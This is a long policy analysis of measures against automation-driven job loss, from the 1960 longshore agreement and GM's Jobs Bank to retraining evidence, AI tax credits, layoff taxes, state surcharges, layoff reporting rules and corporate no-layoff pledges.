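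In 1960, the West Coast longshore union and the employers' association, the Pacific Maritime Association, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The union gave up rules that required extra workers and limited the size of loads. The employers agreed to pay about $29 million by mid-1966. Part of the money went to retirement payments, including $7,920 for a man who left at 65 after 25 years. Another part guaranteed fully registered dockers 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced their work.

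The employers never had to pay the wage guarantee, because cargo grew so quickly that work was plentiful. In 1966 the union divided the unspent $13 million among the fully registered men, about $1,200 each. The next agreement had larger retirement payments but no wage guarantee. Shipping containers then reduced the work much further, and the dockers went on strike for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 and won a new guarantee of 36 hours a week.

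The employers could afford the first agreement because they had agreed a fixed sum in advance and shared one pool of workers, whom a joint hiring hall sent to whichever ship needed them. A docker could stay in work even if his old employer had no job for him, as long as another employer in the port did.

Printers who set type by hand and on Linotype machines at New York newspapers had repeatedly gone on strike against automation. In 1974, their union signed an eleven-year contract that let The New York Times and the Daily News introduce computerised typesetting. In return, the papers guaranteed about 1,800 printers a job for life. The papers also paid people to retire early.

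The Times stopped using hot metal in July 1978, and many printers learned to paste up pages or type into the new system. Their number then fell through retirement and buyouts. The guarantee covered a closed list of people, so the papers did not have to replace anyone who left, and the trade died out as the covered printers left.

A lifetime guarantee also depends on the company surviving. The Daily News went bankrupt in 1991, when fewer than 200 guaranteed printers were left. In 1992 a federal appeals court let it cancel their contract so that a buyer could take over the paper.

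In 1984, the United Auto Workers (UAW) and General Motors (GM) created the Jobs Bank. GM promised not to lay off anyone with at least a year's service because of new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity, and set aside up to $1 billion over six years. Displaced workers went into the bank on full pay and could train, do community work or fill in for absent colleagues until a post opened. In 1990 the union also won limits on layoffs caused by falling sales.

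The bank was meant to hold workers briefly between jobs, which works only if the company has jobs to fill. GM was losing market share and closing plants, and workers could refuse a transfer to a plant more than 50 miles away. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2006 that about 7,500 GM workers were in the bank and that each cost the company $100,000 to $130,000 a year in wages and benefits. That comes to between $750 million and $975 million a year. When GM needed a government rescue, the union suspended the programme, which ended in early 2009.

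Payments for idle workers were a small part of GM's difficulties, and the company accepted the arrangement for 24 years partly to avoid strikes. But the cost of the payments rose as GM's sales fell, when it could least afford them. The dockers' employers avoided this by capping their payments, though they were also lucky that trade grew.

None of the agreements protected people who had not yet started work. The 1960 wage guarantee excluded dockers who were not fully registered, and the newspapers did not need a new generation of printers.

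### Does retraining work?

Retraining is part of nearly all these schemes, but most of the evidence on it comes from programmes for people without a job. In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published a review of 56 randomised US studies, written by the independent researcher David Roodman and its own economist Maxim Massenkoff. On average, people offered a place were two to three percentage points more likely to be in work and earned about $1,000 a year more, at a cost of about $13,000 each. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

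Dividing the cost of training by the gain in employment gives $430,000 to $650,000 for each additional person in work. This makes training look worse than it is, because the gain may last for years and training also raises pay for people who would have worked anyway. Still, it suggests that training alone rarely gets people into work who couldn't otherwise find it.

Programmes that work with hiring employers to train people for a particular industry have achieved gains several times larger. But attempts to copy them have often failed, and Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

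Other reviews have found effects of similar size. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022) covers 40 programmes for unemployed people and finds that they raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points on average. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) reviews 102 randomised trials of training and other help for jobseekers. Only a third of its 668 estimates were positive and statistically significant.

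For workers displaced by technology, the kind of job they move to also matters. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed more than 23 million records from the main US public training programme between 2017 and 2023. They measured how routine each participant's work was before and after training, as a sign of how easily a machine could do it. The programme rarely moved people into less exposed work, and many returned to the field they had left. Employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, succeeded most often, though this may be partly because employers picked the most promising applicants.

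A programme can also fail before it trains anyone. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who could show that imports caused by trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications, partly because the legal test was strict, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). After Congress loosened the test in 1974, officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Proving that AI was the major cause of a job loss would be at least as hard as meeting the 1962 test, because layoffs are hard to attribute to AI.

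The training itself may have helped. Equitable Growth cites a 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci, which found that recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not. People who choose to train may be more determined or have better prospects, so this comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial.

### Training people who already have a job

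Training should work better for retained staff than for the people in these studies, because they have a recent work record, they know the company and its customers, and their employer can train them for a particular post. But the average gain for jobseekers is only $1,000 a year, or $83 a month, whereas the clerk in the earlier example had to raise her output by 1,300 a month to be worth redeploying.

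There is less evidence on training for employees, and it gives little reason to expect large effects from courses alone. In a Swiss experiment, researchers gave course vouchers to about 2,400 randomly chosen adults, many of them employed. Guido Schwerdt and colleagues (2012) found no significant effect on earnings or employment a year later. Christine Singer and Ott-Siim Toomet (2013) estimated that subsidised training for German employees over 45 in small and medium-sized firms raised their chance of still being in paid work two years later by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

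Subsidies can also change when firms train people rather than how many they train. The Netherlands once gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek (2004) found that workers just over 40 received 15% to 20% more training than those just under, mainly because employers had postponed courses until workers turned 40.

None of these studies covered workers whose tasks a machine had taken over. The German factories that installed robots are a closer case, but they had other work to give people.

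### When redeployment can succeed

The main condition is therefore that the firm has a post it needs to fill. Suppose an insurer has 60 surplus clerks, and retirements and growth will create 20 suitable posts now, 20 in a year and 20 in two years. Retraining a clerk costs 6,000, while dismissing her and hiring an outsider later costs 11,000. While a clerk waits for a post, she costs the firm 1,000 a month more than she produces.

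- The insurer retrains the first 20 clerks without a subsidy, because that saves it 5,000 each.
- Keeping the second 20 for a year costs 12,000 each before retraining, or 18,000 in total. The insurer needs a subsidy of 7,000 per clerk.
- The last 20 cost 30,000 each, so the insurer needs 19,000 per clerk.

If a dismissed clerk would cost the government 12,000 in benefits and lost tax, the government gains by paying for the second group and loses by paying for the third. It breaks even at a wait of 17 months, which is within the 12 to 24 months that most of the European schemes allow. This assumes that a waiting clerk still produces 3,000 a month. If the software does all her work, the firm loses her whole pay of 4,000 each month, and the break-even wait falls to about four months.

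The government gains less if the outsider who would have taken the post is unemployed. The case for a scheme is stronger if no outsider with the right skills is available, which is when firms are most willing to retrain their own staff.

The clerk also has to be able and willing to do the new job. Fraud investigation uses what she knows about claims, so she could learn it in weeks. Programming would take much longer. A job in another city may not suit someone with a family, as GM found. If the new job pays less, she may prefer severance.

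Large firms are more likely to meet these conditions than small ones. A company with 5,000 employees and a turnover of 8% has about 400 openings a year, and some of them will suit a displaced clerk. A firm with 50 employees and the same turnover has four. Small firms would need to share openings, as the West Coast docks did through their hiring hall. An industry or a region could set up something similar for clerks if some of its employers were still hiring. Transfer companies already work across employers, but they start only after the worker has lost the job. By then the old employer has little reason to pay for more than a short course.

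## Would credits or taxes aimed at AI change what firms do?

Some European governments run schemes for lasting change, but American politicians and AI companies have mostly proposed changing the taxes firms pay when they adopt AI, train staff or cut jobs. Hardly any of these proposals has become law, so the best evidence on how firms would respond comes from a tax on layoffs that US states have charged for decades.

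### The tax difference between software and staff

Suppose an American insurer can pay a clerk $4,000 a month or pay the same amount for software that does her work. It can deduct either cost from its taxable profit, but it also owes payroll tax of 7.65% on her wages, or $306, and a small unemployment insurance tax. It owes nothing similar on the software. Her wage would have to be about 7% lower than the price of the software for the two to cost the insurer the same.

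Revana Sharfuddin, of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, sees a further bias in how quickly firms can deduct costs. As Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) summarises her argument, a US business can deduct the whole cost of an AI system at once but faces many restrictions when it deducts training. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because firms also deduct wages at once, so immediate deduction treats AI systems and staff equally.

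The second half matters more for redeployment. An employer can give a worker up to $5,250 a year in tax-free help with education. Above that, the worker usually owes tax on the help unless the course relates to her current job, so a clerk who retrains for a different occupation may have to pay it. Sharfuddin would abolish the cap and let firms deduct all job-related training immediately.

Bill Gates recently argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). But a 7% difference can only change the choice when the worker and the software cost nearly the same. If the software costs $1,000 a month, the insurer will prefer it under any plausible payroll tax.

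### Credits for firms that keep or train staff

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed multi-year tax credits for companies that retain workers and move them into "substantially different roles" when they adopt AI. It listed the credits among measures worth taking while unemployment is still around 5%. It did not specify a rate or duration, or how officials would judge whether a role was different enough. An insurer could, for example, change a clerk's title to "claims automation supervisor" and claim the credit for someone it would have kept anyway.

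Anthropic concedes that such credits can prop up low-productivity firms and that a workable design would have to overcome the noncompliance and fraud seen in earlier US programmes. It also warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm if AI permanently lowers demand for labour, because they tie people's incomes more closely to their jobs. Anthropic has an interest in the proposal, since the credit would use public money to help its customers adopt AI with less resistance from staff.

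Much of the money could go to firms for workers they would have kept anyway. In the earlier example of an insurer with 60 surplus clerks, the insurer would redeploy the first 20 without a subsidy and the next 20 for 7,000 each. A credit of 7,000 for every redeployed clerk would pay for both groups, so the government would spend 280,000 to save 20 jobs, or 14,000 each. That is more than the 12,000 in benefits and lost tax that each dismissal would have cost it.

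A credit for training would do even less to keep people. The *AI Workforce Training Act*, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2026, would give firms a tax credit worth 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would cover course fees, in-house training and wages during courses on subjects such as writing prompts, data literacy and AI ethics. The bill went to the Ways and Means Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

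The bill does not require the firm to keep anyone. An insurer with 100 clerks could train 40 of them to use the software, claim up to $100,000 and dismiss the other 60. The training might even make it easier for the insurer to manage without the clerks it dismissed.

The credit would also do little for redeployment. In an earlier example, retraining a clerk cost 14,000 in total, and the firm would have saved 3,000 by dismissing her and hiring an outsider. If those amounts were dollars, the firm would reach the credit's $2,500 limit. But it could not also deduct the spending that the credit covered, so at the 21% federal tax rate the credit would be worth $1,975, too little to close the gap. A course in fraud investigation would not count as AI training either. Lawmakers could improve the bill by covering training for any new post and reclaiming the credit if the firm dismissed the trainee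 within, say, a year.

RAISE US, the organisation behind the white-collar employment estimate described earlier, plans to test incentives before governments adopt them widely. Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched it on 25 June 2026 (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). It will work with the governors of Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It aims to raise $1 billion over several years and had more than half of that at its launch.

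RAISE US intends to design incentives for employers to retrain and redeploy staff. It also plans to work with academic researchers to test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, and short-time compensation, the American name for short-time work. It has not yet published terms or results for any of these. Its first state projects mostly help people who are not in at-risk jobs. They include a career-guidance platform in Arkansas and, in Maryland, support for displaced workers who start businesses and a service year in fields such as health care.

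RAISE US's backers include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. It says that companies will not fund its policy research. A company's sponsorship does not mean that it will avoid cuts. IBM and Workday, two other backers, have cited AI in their recent job cuts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are funding RAISE US* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* reports that Amazon spent more than $1 billion on retraining while it accelerated warehouse automation.

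RAISE US says it will judge its work by whether workers find and keep good jobs. Those outcomes alone would not show whether an incentive changed what firms did, because firms that volunteer for a redeployment trial are likely to have vacancies to fill. To find out, the organisation would need to offer the incentive to a random half of the firms that applied, then compare how many named workers each half kept and how many people each half hired.

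### What happened when layoffs raised a firm's taxes

US states already tax layoffs in general, through experience rating. When a former employee claims unemployment benefits, the state charges them to the employer's account and later raises the employer's unemployment insurance tax rate. This also gives employers a reason to dispute claims.

Many states calculate a firm's unemployment insurance tax rate from the benefits its former workers claimed over the past three years, divided by its taxable payroll over the same period. After three years, a layoff no longer affects the rate. Other states keep a running balance of the taxes a firm has paid minus the benefits its workers have claimed, so a large layoff can raise its taxes for much longer. Every state sets a maximum rate, and a firm already at the maximum pays nothing more, at least for the moment, if it dismisses another worker.

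Duggan, Johnston and Guo (2022), in *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer*, calculated how much more tax a firm would pay in the following year if it laid off a tenth of its staff. They used the US averages, assuming that 32% of those laid off would claim benefits, for 16 weeks each. The average increase was $89 per worker on the payroll. A firm with 100 employees that laid off ten would pay $8,900, or $890 per layoff, which is about a week's pay. Over the three years that the layoffs affected its tax rate, it would pay about $2,700 per layoff.

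The researchers then tested whether firms cut fewer jobs where this penalty was higher, using employment in 79 industries across 46 states from 2001 to 2018. Local employment could itself have influenced tax rates, so they measured each fall in demand by the change in the same industry in the rest of the country. When an industry changed by 10% elsewhere, it changed by about 9% in the state.

The average penalty reduced the response to a fall by about 11%, so a state's industry would shrink by roughly 8% instead of 9%. The penalty made no difference when industries grew. The effect was larger in industries with few layoffs. Industries with the highest tax rates, such as construction and temporary staffing, cut jobs just as much whatever the penalty.

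Duggan and colleagues estimate that experience rating prevented 852,000 job losses in 2008, about 0.6% of all US jobs. That is a worthwhile gain from a small charge, but not enough to have stopped the recession. States with high penalties may also have differed in other ways that protected jobs. The estimates stayed similar when the researchers compared industries within the same state and year, but that comparison left little variation in the penalty.

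Earlier research found drawbacks that this study was not designed to measure fully. In Florida, higher unemployment insurance taxes reduced hiring. Manufacturers with plants in several states were more likely to close those in high-tax states during downturns. The tax also rises most for firms that have just been in trouble, so some of the jobs it saves in a recession may come at the expense of jobs in the recovery.

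### What a layoff tax would do about AI

Some of the industry declines in this study were lasting. US manufacturing lost jobs for much of the period, and many never returned. Duggan and colleagues did not separate lasting declines from short ones, so the 11% is an average of the two.

The penalty is also small compared with what AI can save. If software costing $1,000 a month replaces a clerk who costs $4,000, the insurer would recover the $2,700 penalty in less than a month. But in a recession, the clerk may still do work worth most of her pay, so the firm loses little by keeping her, and a small penalty can be enough to prevent the layoff.

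States could charge firms more for dismissing workers. In the earlier example, severance makes it worth keeping a surplus clerk who will retire, quit or move to another post within six months. If the firm also had to pay the 12,000 that her dismissal costs the government, it would be worth keeping her if she would leave or move within 18 months. That would help older clerks and those waiting for a suitable vacancy, but not a 35-year-old with no other post to move to in the firm.

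The larger charge would make firms more reluctant to hire. If a firm thinks there is a one-in-four chance that software will replace a recruit, the charge adds 3,000 to the expected cost of hiring her. Duggan and colleagues note critics' objection that experience rating charges employers for the harm of a layoff but doesn't reward them for the benefit of a new job. A government could offset part of the effect on hiring by using the revenue to cut taxes on new recruits.

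Raising the maximum unemployment tax per worker would matter as much as raising the rate. In 2022 California taxed only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, at no more than 6.2%, so a firm could owe at most $434 per worker a year. Oregon taxed the first $47,700 at up to 5.4%, for a maximum of $2,576. An insurer in California that dismissed 60 of its 100 clerks would soon reach the limit and could dismiss the rest without owing more tax.

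The big advantage of a layoff tax over every measure aimed at AI is that nobody has to establish why the firm cut the job. Its main weakness is that firms can avoid it through attrition. People who quit usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so an insurance company that waits for its clerks to leave and doesn't replace them pays no tax.

### Surcharges on firms that cut jobs

The Connecticut General Assembly's Senate Bill 515, *An Act Concerning the Connecticut Workforce and a Productivity Gap Surcharge* (2026), would require the state's budget office to write a plan for taxing firms whose payroll falls while their output holds steady or rises. The surcharge would apply whatever the reason for the fall in payroll, including attrition. Firms that raised productivity with a stable workforce would receive a permanent tax exemption. If lawmakers had not acted on the plan by July 2027, the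 office would put it into effect itself.

The bill passed the finance committee by 34 votes to 20 and stalled in the Senate, but lawmakers added its language to a budget bill approved on 2 May. *‘Productivity Tax’ Resurfaces in Budget Bill* (2026), from CBIA, the state's main business lobby, reports that the budget office must develop a formula and submit a plan by 1 January 2027. Nobody pays the surcharge yet, and its rate is undecided. Legislative analysts expected the office to need a consultant, at a cost of up to $300,000.

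The surcharge formula will be hard to write. Sharfuddin, writing in CT Mirror, argues that revenue can rise and payroll fall for many reasons unrelated to technology, such as a reorganisation, a new mix of products or higher prices. Suppose a firm with 50 employees and $10 million in revenue increases its revenue by 5% through higher prices and does not replace someone who retires. Its revenue per employee rises by 7%, which could trigger the surcharge even if the firm has never bought any AI.

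The exemption has the opposite problem, because it rewards firms that change nothing. The bill exempted revenue above the firm's average for the past three years if the increase came from "collaborative technology". A firm that grows by 4% a year is always about 8% above that average. Almost every firm uses some software that helps its staff, so most growing firms with stable staffing could claim the exemption.

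Sharfuddin expects firms to keep payroll near the surcharge threshold by delaying layoffs, changing hiring plans or moving work outside the company. Moving existing work to a contractor would lower payroll and so trigger the surcharge. But a growing firm could give new work to contractors from the start, which would keep its payroll baseline low and leave it no payroll for that work to cut later. The surcharge therefore also gives firms a reason not to increase payroll.

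New York lawmakers have proposed taxing displacement directly. One bill, the workforce stabilization act, would add a surcharge of 2% of business income for certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that displace more than a set number of employees with AI (Plural Policy's *Establishes the New York workforce stabilization act*). It was in a Senate committee in January 2026. Because using AI is enough to trigger the surcharge, a firm that keeps all its staff could pay as much as one that dismisses half of them. Even if the surcharge applied only to displacement, a company past the threshold would pay nothing more for displacing another hundred people. A separate "robot tax act", which would tax firms for using technology to displace workers, went to an Assembly committee in January 2025.

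Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would set conditions instead of a rate for businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), a firm that eliminates jobs because of AI would have to name the tasks it is automating and the supplier of the system. Affected employees would get 90 days of continued work or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. Firms that broke the rules could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years and pay up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. The Assembly's version had reached its second committee by late April.

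For a clerk earning $4,000 a month, 90 days of pay comes to about $12,000, several times the average unemployment tax penalty. But an employer required to keep her for only 90 days would probably treat the requirement as a longer notice period. Losing state incentives would matter most to large companies that receive them and little to other firms.

### What employers have said when asked

A tax or credit that depends on whether AI displaced a worker requires someone to report that it did. New York has tested whether employers will do so. Since March 2025, firms that notify the state of a mass layoff have had to say on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, name the technology.

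In almost a year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that still no notice had listed AI.

Employers nationwide attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025 to AI. If New York's notices had followed the same pattern, notices covering about 1,300 workers would have cited it. New York's mix of industries differs from the country's, and some announced cuts never lead to a notice, but the absence of any notices citing AI suggests that firms are avoiding the question.

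Employers have several reasons not to tick the automation box on the state labour department's form. The state added the question without changing the law, so employers may think it is optional. The form does not define automation or explain whether a contributing cause counts. AI-washing is aimed at investors, so firms have no reason to do it on this form. If ticking the box also raised a firm's taxes, it would have more reason to leave the box blank.

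Other states are putting the question into law:

- Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026 and requires layoff notices to cover whether AI or other technology is connected to the cuts.
- California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September. It starts in July 2027 and requires the state to publish quarterly totals. It leaves the existing 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains.
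- New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act this year, but the governor had not signed it by 27 August. It would require annual reports from listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees.

The New York act is the most useful of these for measuring attrition, because it would also require firms to count the posts they chose not to refill because of AI (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would set up national reporting of AI-related layoffs. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews six federal bills introduced in the year to March 2026 and questions whether layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI.

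These rules could still provide useful statistics, as long as no large sums of money depend on the answers. A state that wanted both good data and a surcharge would do better to base the surcharge on something else.

### Taxes on AI itself

A tax on the sale of AI avoids most of the attribution problem, because it applies however the customer uses the software. On 7 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the House. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell (the units of text in which they measure usage) or on their revenue from AI products, whichever came to more. Osmonbekov reports starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or lower. The rates would rise with unemployment.

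Casar's office presents the tax partly as a way to save jobs, by helping to cancel the tax break for automating them (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). At the starting rate of 3%, the effect would be small. If the supplier passed on the full tax, software costing $4,000 a month would cost $120 more, while the payroll tax on a clerk paid the same amount is $306. Software costing $1,000 a month would cost $30 more, and the insurer would still save almost $3,000 a month. The recommended rates in the models described earlier, which support taxing automation, were 5% to 10%, and even those were meant only to slow adoption.

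The tax would fall on AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. A hospital that gives nurses an AI assistant and dismisses nobody would pay the same rate as an insurer that replaces its clerks. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says it would raise little money if AI turns out not to replace many workers. But AI companies' revenue could also grow because their products make employees more useful, and the tax would then raise a lot of money even with no job losses to pay for.

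The attribution problem also arises with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Under the bill, a company using one would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Firms could therefore avoid the tax by switching to such a model and describing it as a tool for their staff.

Most of the bill's help for workers would come from spending the tax revenue. It would create a Work Protection Administration to give grants for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care for children and older people. The grants would help people who have already lost their jobs, even if the tax did not change what employers do. The same is true of other federal proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has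 suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute.

### Ways round each measure

A firm can often reduce its staff without triggering the measure meant to stop it. The table shows what would happen if a clerk quit and the insurer left her post empty, or if it dismissed her and gave the work to a contractor.

| Measure | Must someone show that AI caused the cut? | Clerk quits, post stays empty | Contractor takes over the work | Likely effect on hiring |
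|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redeployment credit | Yes | No credit, no penalty | No credit, no penalty | Fewer outside recruits for the posts that displaced staff fill |
| Training credit | No | No effect | No effect | Little |
| Layoff tax | No | Untaxed | Taxed if she claims benefits | Discourages it |
| Surcharge on falling payroll | No | Taxed if revenue holds up | Taxed if revenue holds up | Discourages it, since a larger payroll can fall further |
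| Surcharge on displacement | Yes | Probably untaxed | Untaxed unless AI caused it | Discourages it in exposed jobs |
| Tax on AI sales | Only for open-weight models | Taxed if software does the work | Taxed if the contractor uses AI | Slightly encourages it |

No measure in the table does well on every test. Those that cover attrition either wrongly apply to ordinary business changes, as Connecticut's might, or are too small at the proposed rates to change many decisions.

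Competition from firms that a rule doesn't cover is another difficulty. Anthropic says that if disruption reached recession levels, it would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of displacement, but only if they applied to all firms alike, because a firm that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. A Connecticut insurer competes with companies in states with no surcharge. If it kept 60 surplus clerks to avoid the charge, at a loss of $720,000 a year, its rivals could undercut its prices and the state might lose the firm's other jobs as well.

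A national rule would solve that problem but not the problem of new firms. A start-up that runs its claims department on AI from the start has no clerks to dismiss and no payroll to reduce, so it would escape a layoff tax and both kinds of surcharge. Of the penalties, only a tax on AI sales would apply to it. Credits for redeployment would favour the established insurer, because only a firm with displaced staff could claim them. That could justify a modest credit, if the aim is to stop penalties from driving customers to companies that never employed clerks.

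## Do firms keep promises not to cut jobs?

Taxes and subsidies change the cost of dismissing workers. A firm can also make dismissals harder for itself by promising not to cut jobs, and how much harder depends on what happens if it breaks the promise. A chief executive who abandons a public statement risks little more than embarrassment. A company that breaks a union contract may face a strike or a tribunal, and one that breaks a takeover undertaking can end up in court.

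### Statements with an expiry date

On 25 March 2020, as lockdowns spread, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, wrote on Twitter that the company pledged "not to conduct any significant lay offs over the next 90 days". CRN's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Pledges ‘No Significant Layoffs’ Amid Coronavirus Crisis* (2020) reproduces the post. Fox Business' *Salesforce.com to cut 1,000 jobs* reports that he urged other chief executives to make the same promise.

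The 90 days ended in late June. On 25 August Salesforce reported quarterly sales of $5.15 billion, well above forecasts, and the next day it confirmed it was cutting nearly 1,000 of its 50,000 jobs. Its shares rose 26% that day (Vanian 2020, *After blockbuster quarter, Salesforce lays off nearly 1,000 employees*). The people affected had 60 days to find another role inside the company, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce confirms around 1,000 layoffs after monster quarter*.

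Salesforce kept its pledge, but it might have done much the same without one. As the earlier example of a temporary shock showed, a firm that cannot tell whether its customers will return has good reason to wait three months before dismissing anyone.

Other companies made longer promises that spring. Morgan Stanley ruled out job cuts for the rest of 2020, and its next large round of cuts, about 1,600 people, came in December 2022. ServiceNow, another software company, also promised no layoffs in 2020, and its workforce grew that year. Citigroup and Wells Fargo only paused their planned cuts, and both had resumed them by September. Such promises seem to have been rarer in the previous recession. Jeffrey Pfeffer, of Stanford's business school, said in 2020 that he did not recall many companies making them in 2009, according to the Daily Herald.

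None of these promises concerned automation. In September 2025 Benioff said Salesforce had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other jobs.

On 20 May 2026, as part of an AI reorganisation, Meta laid off 10% of its staff and moved another 7,000 people to AI projects. The same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to employees that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" (Paul 2026, *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*). Employees replied by quoting the words "expect" and "company-wide" back at him. His statement was a forecast rather than a commitment, and it would still be true if Meta cut jobs one department at a time.

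In June Zuckerberg repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. He admitted mistakes in the reorganisation but added, "I don't want to over promise", according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026).

A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), later showed that in January Meta's executives had planned two waves of layoffs, in May and November, and had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second, so the memo announced a decision he had already made.

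The Reuters reporters describe employees in open revolt, investors who doubted the spending on AI, and internal data suggesting that the AI agents were not raising productivity as hoped. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) also attributes the cancellation to the agents' poor results. If so, Meta's promise was easy to make because the company still needed the people. The promise would be harder to keep once the agents could do the work, and it expires at the end of December 2026.

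The original plan also included closing vacancies and pushing out people whom managers judged to be poor performers. Meta could do both without breaking a promise about company-wide layoffs.

### Did signing a statement of principles reduce layoffs?

Individual cases cannot show whether a promise changed anything, because nobody knows what the firm would have done without it. The best-studied pledge came from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies. In August 2019, 181 of them committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement mentioned fair pay and training but not layoffs, so a company could cut jobs without contradicting it.

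The pandemic tested the signatories within months. Tyler Wry, a management professor at the Wharton School, compared them with similar companies that had not signed. Signatories were almost 20% more likely to announce layoffs or furloughs in the first four weeks of the crisis, according to The Atlantic's *Beware of Corporate Promises*. JUST Capital, a non-profit that rates how companies treat their workers, found that 28% of the companies it tracked announced such cuts. If that was the rate among firms that did not sign, the rate among signatories would be about 33%, or five more companies in every hundred.

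Wry had no firm explanation. He mentioned the psychological finding that people who make a moral gesture sometimes feel freer to behave badly afterwards, but had not tested whether this applied to companies. He put the result more mildly in an interview that August, saying that signatories did no better than other large companies (Ryssdal, Hollenhorst and Palacios, 2020, *How are CEOs doing on their stakeholders pledge?*). The worst responses came from the signatories that had returned the most money to shareholders before they signed.

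He also said that signatories had treated people worse than comparable firms even before 2019 and had begun to improve after signing. That makes it hard to blame the statement for the layoffs, because the signatories may have been quicker to cut jobs all along.

Studies that look at other kinds of behaviour mostly find that signing made little difference:

- Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to match them in size and industry. Signatories broke labour and environmental laws more often before the statement, and did not improve relative to the other firms afterwards. The researchers did not measure layoffs.
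- Ward, Bufalari and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Inequality*, scored companies' response to the pandemic using data on public sentiment. US signatories scored 0.82 points lower than other companies, a negligible difference. Companies that had handled the relevant issues well over the previous five years scored 11.34 points higher.
- Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a kinder verdict. Signatories had better ratings for their treatment of employees in 2019, and were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

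Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored signatories higher, but these scores may be weak evidence of how companies behave. The researchers' earlier work suggests that companies score higher for publishing information about themselves, not for obeying the law.

DiNapoli, Kerber and Randewich (2021), in *Investor payouts and job cuts jar with U.S. companies' social pledge*, reported that the chief executives who signed did not legally bind their companies, and most did not ask their boards for approval. Two months after signing, AT&T agreed to cut costs and pay more to shareholders under pressure from the investment fund Elliott. By September 2020 it had eliminated 23,000 jobs, about 9% of the total. AT&T said that most of these went through attrition and voluntary departures. One technician who took a buyout said that managers had warned him of a later layoff on worse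 terms, which suggests that workers can be pressured into departures described as voluntary.

How a company had treated its workers predicted layoffs and furloughs better than whether it had signed a pledge. Among companies that entered the pandemic in good financial health, those that JUST Capital had rated above average for their treatment of workers were 29 percentage points less likely to lay off or furlough staff. This comparison can't establish cause, since companies that treat workers well may also sell things that people kept buying during lockdowns.

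### What AI companies have pledged

Many promises about AI concern training rather than jobs. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, 25 technology companies pledged to support more than 120 million workers by 2030. Valkhof and Pipic, in *AI at work*, list the pledge's three parts as access to AI tools, digital and human skills, and routes into technology jobs for people without the usual qualifications.

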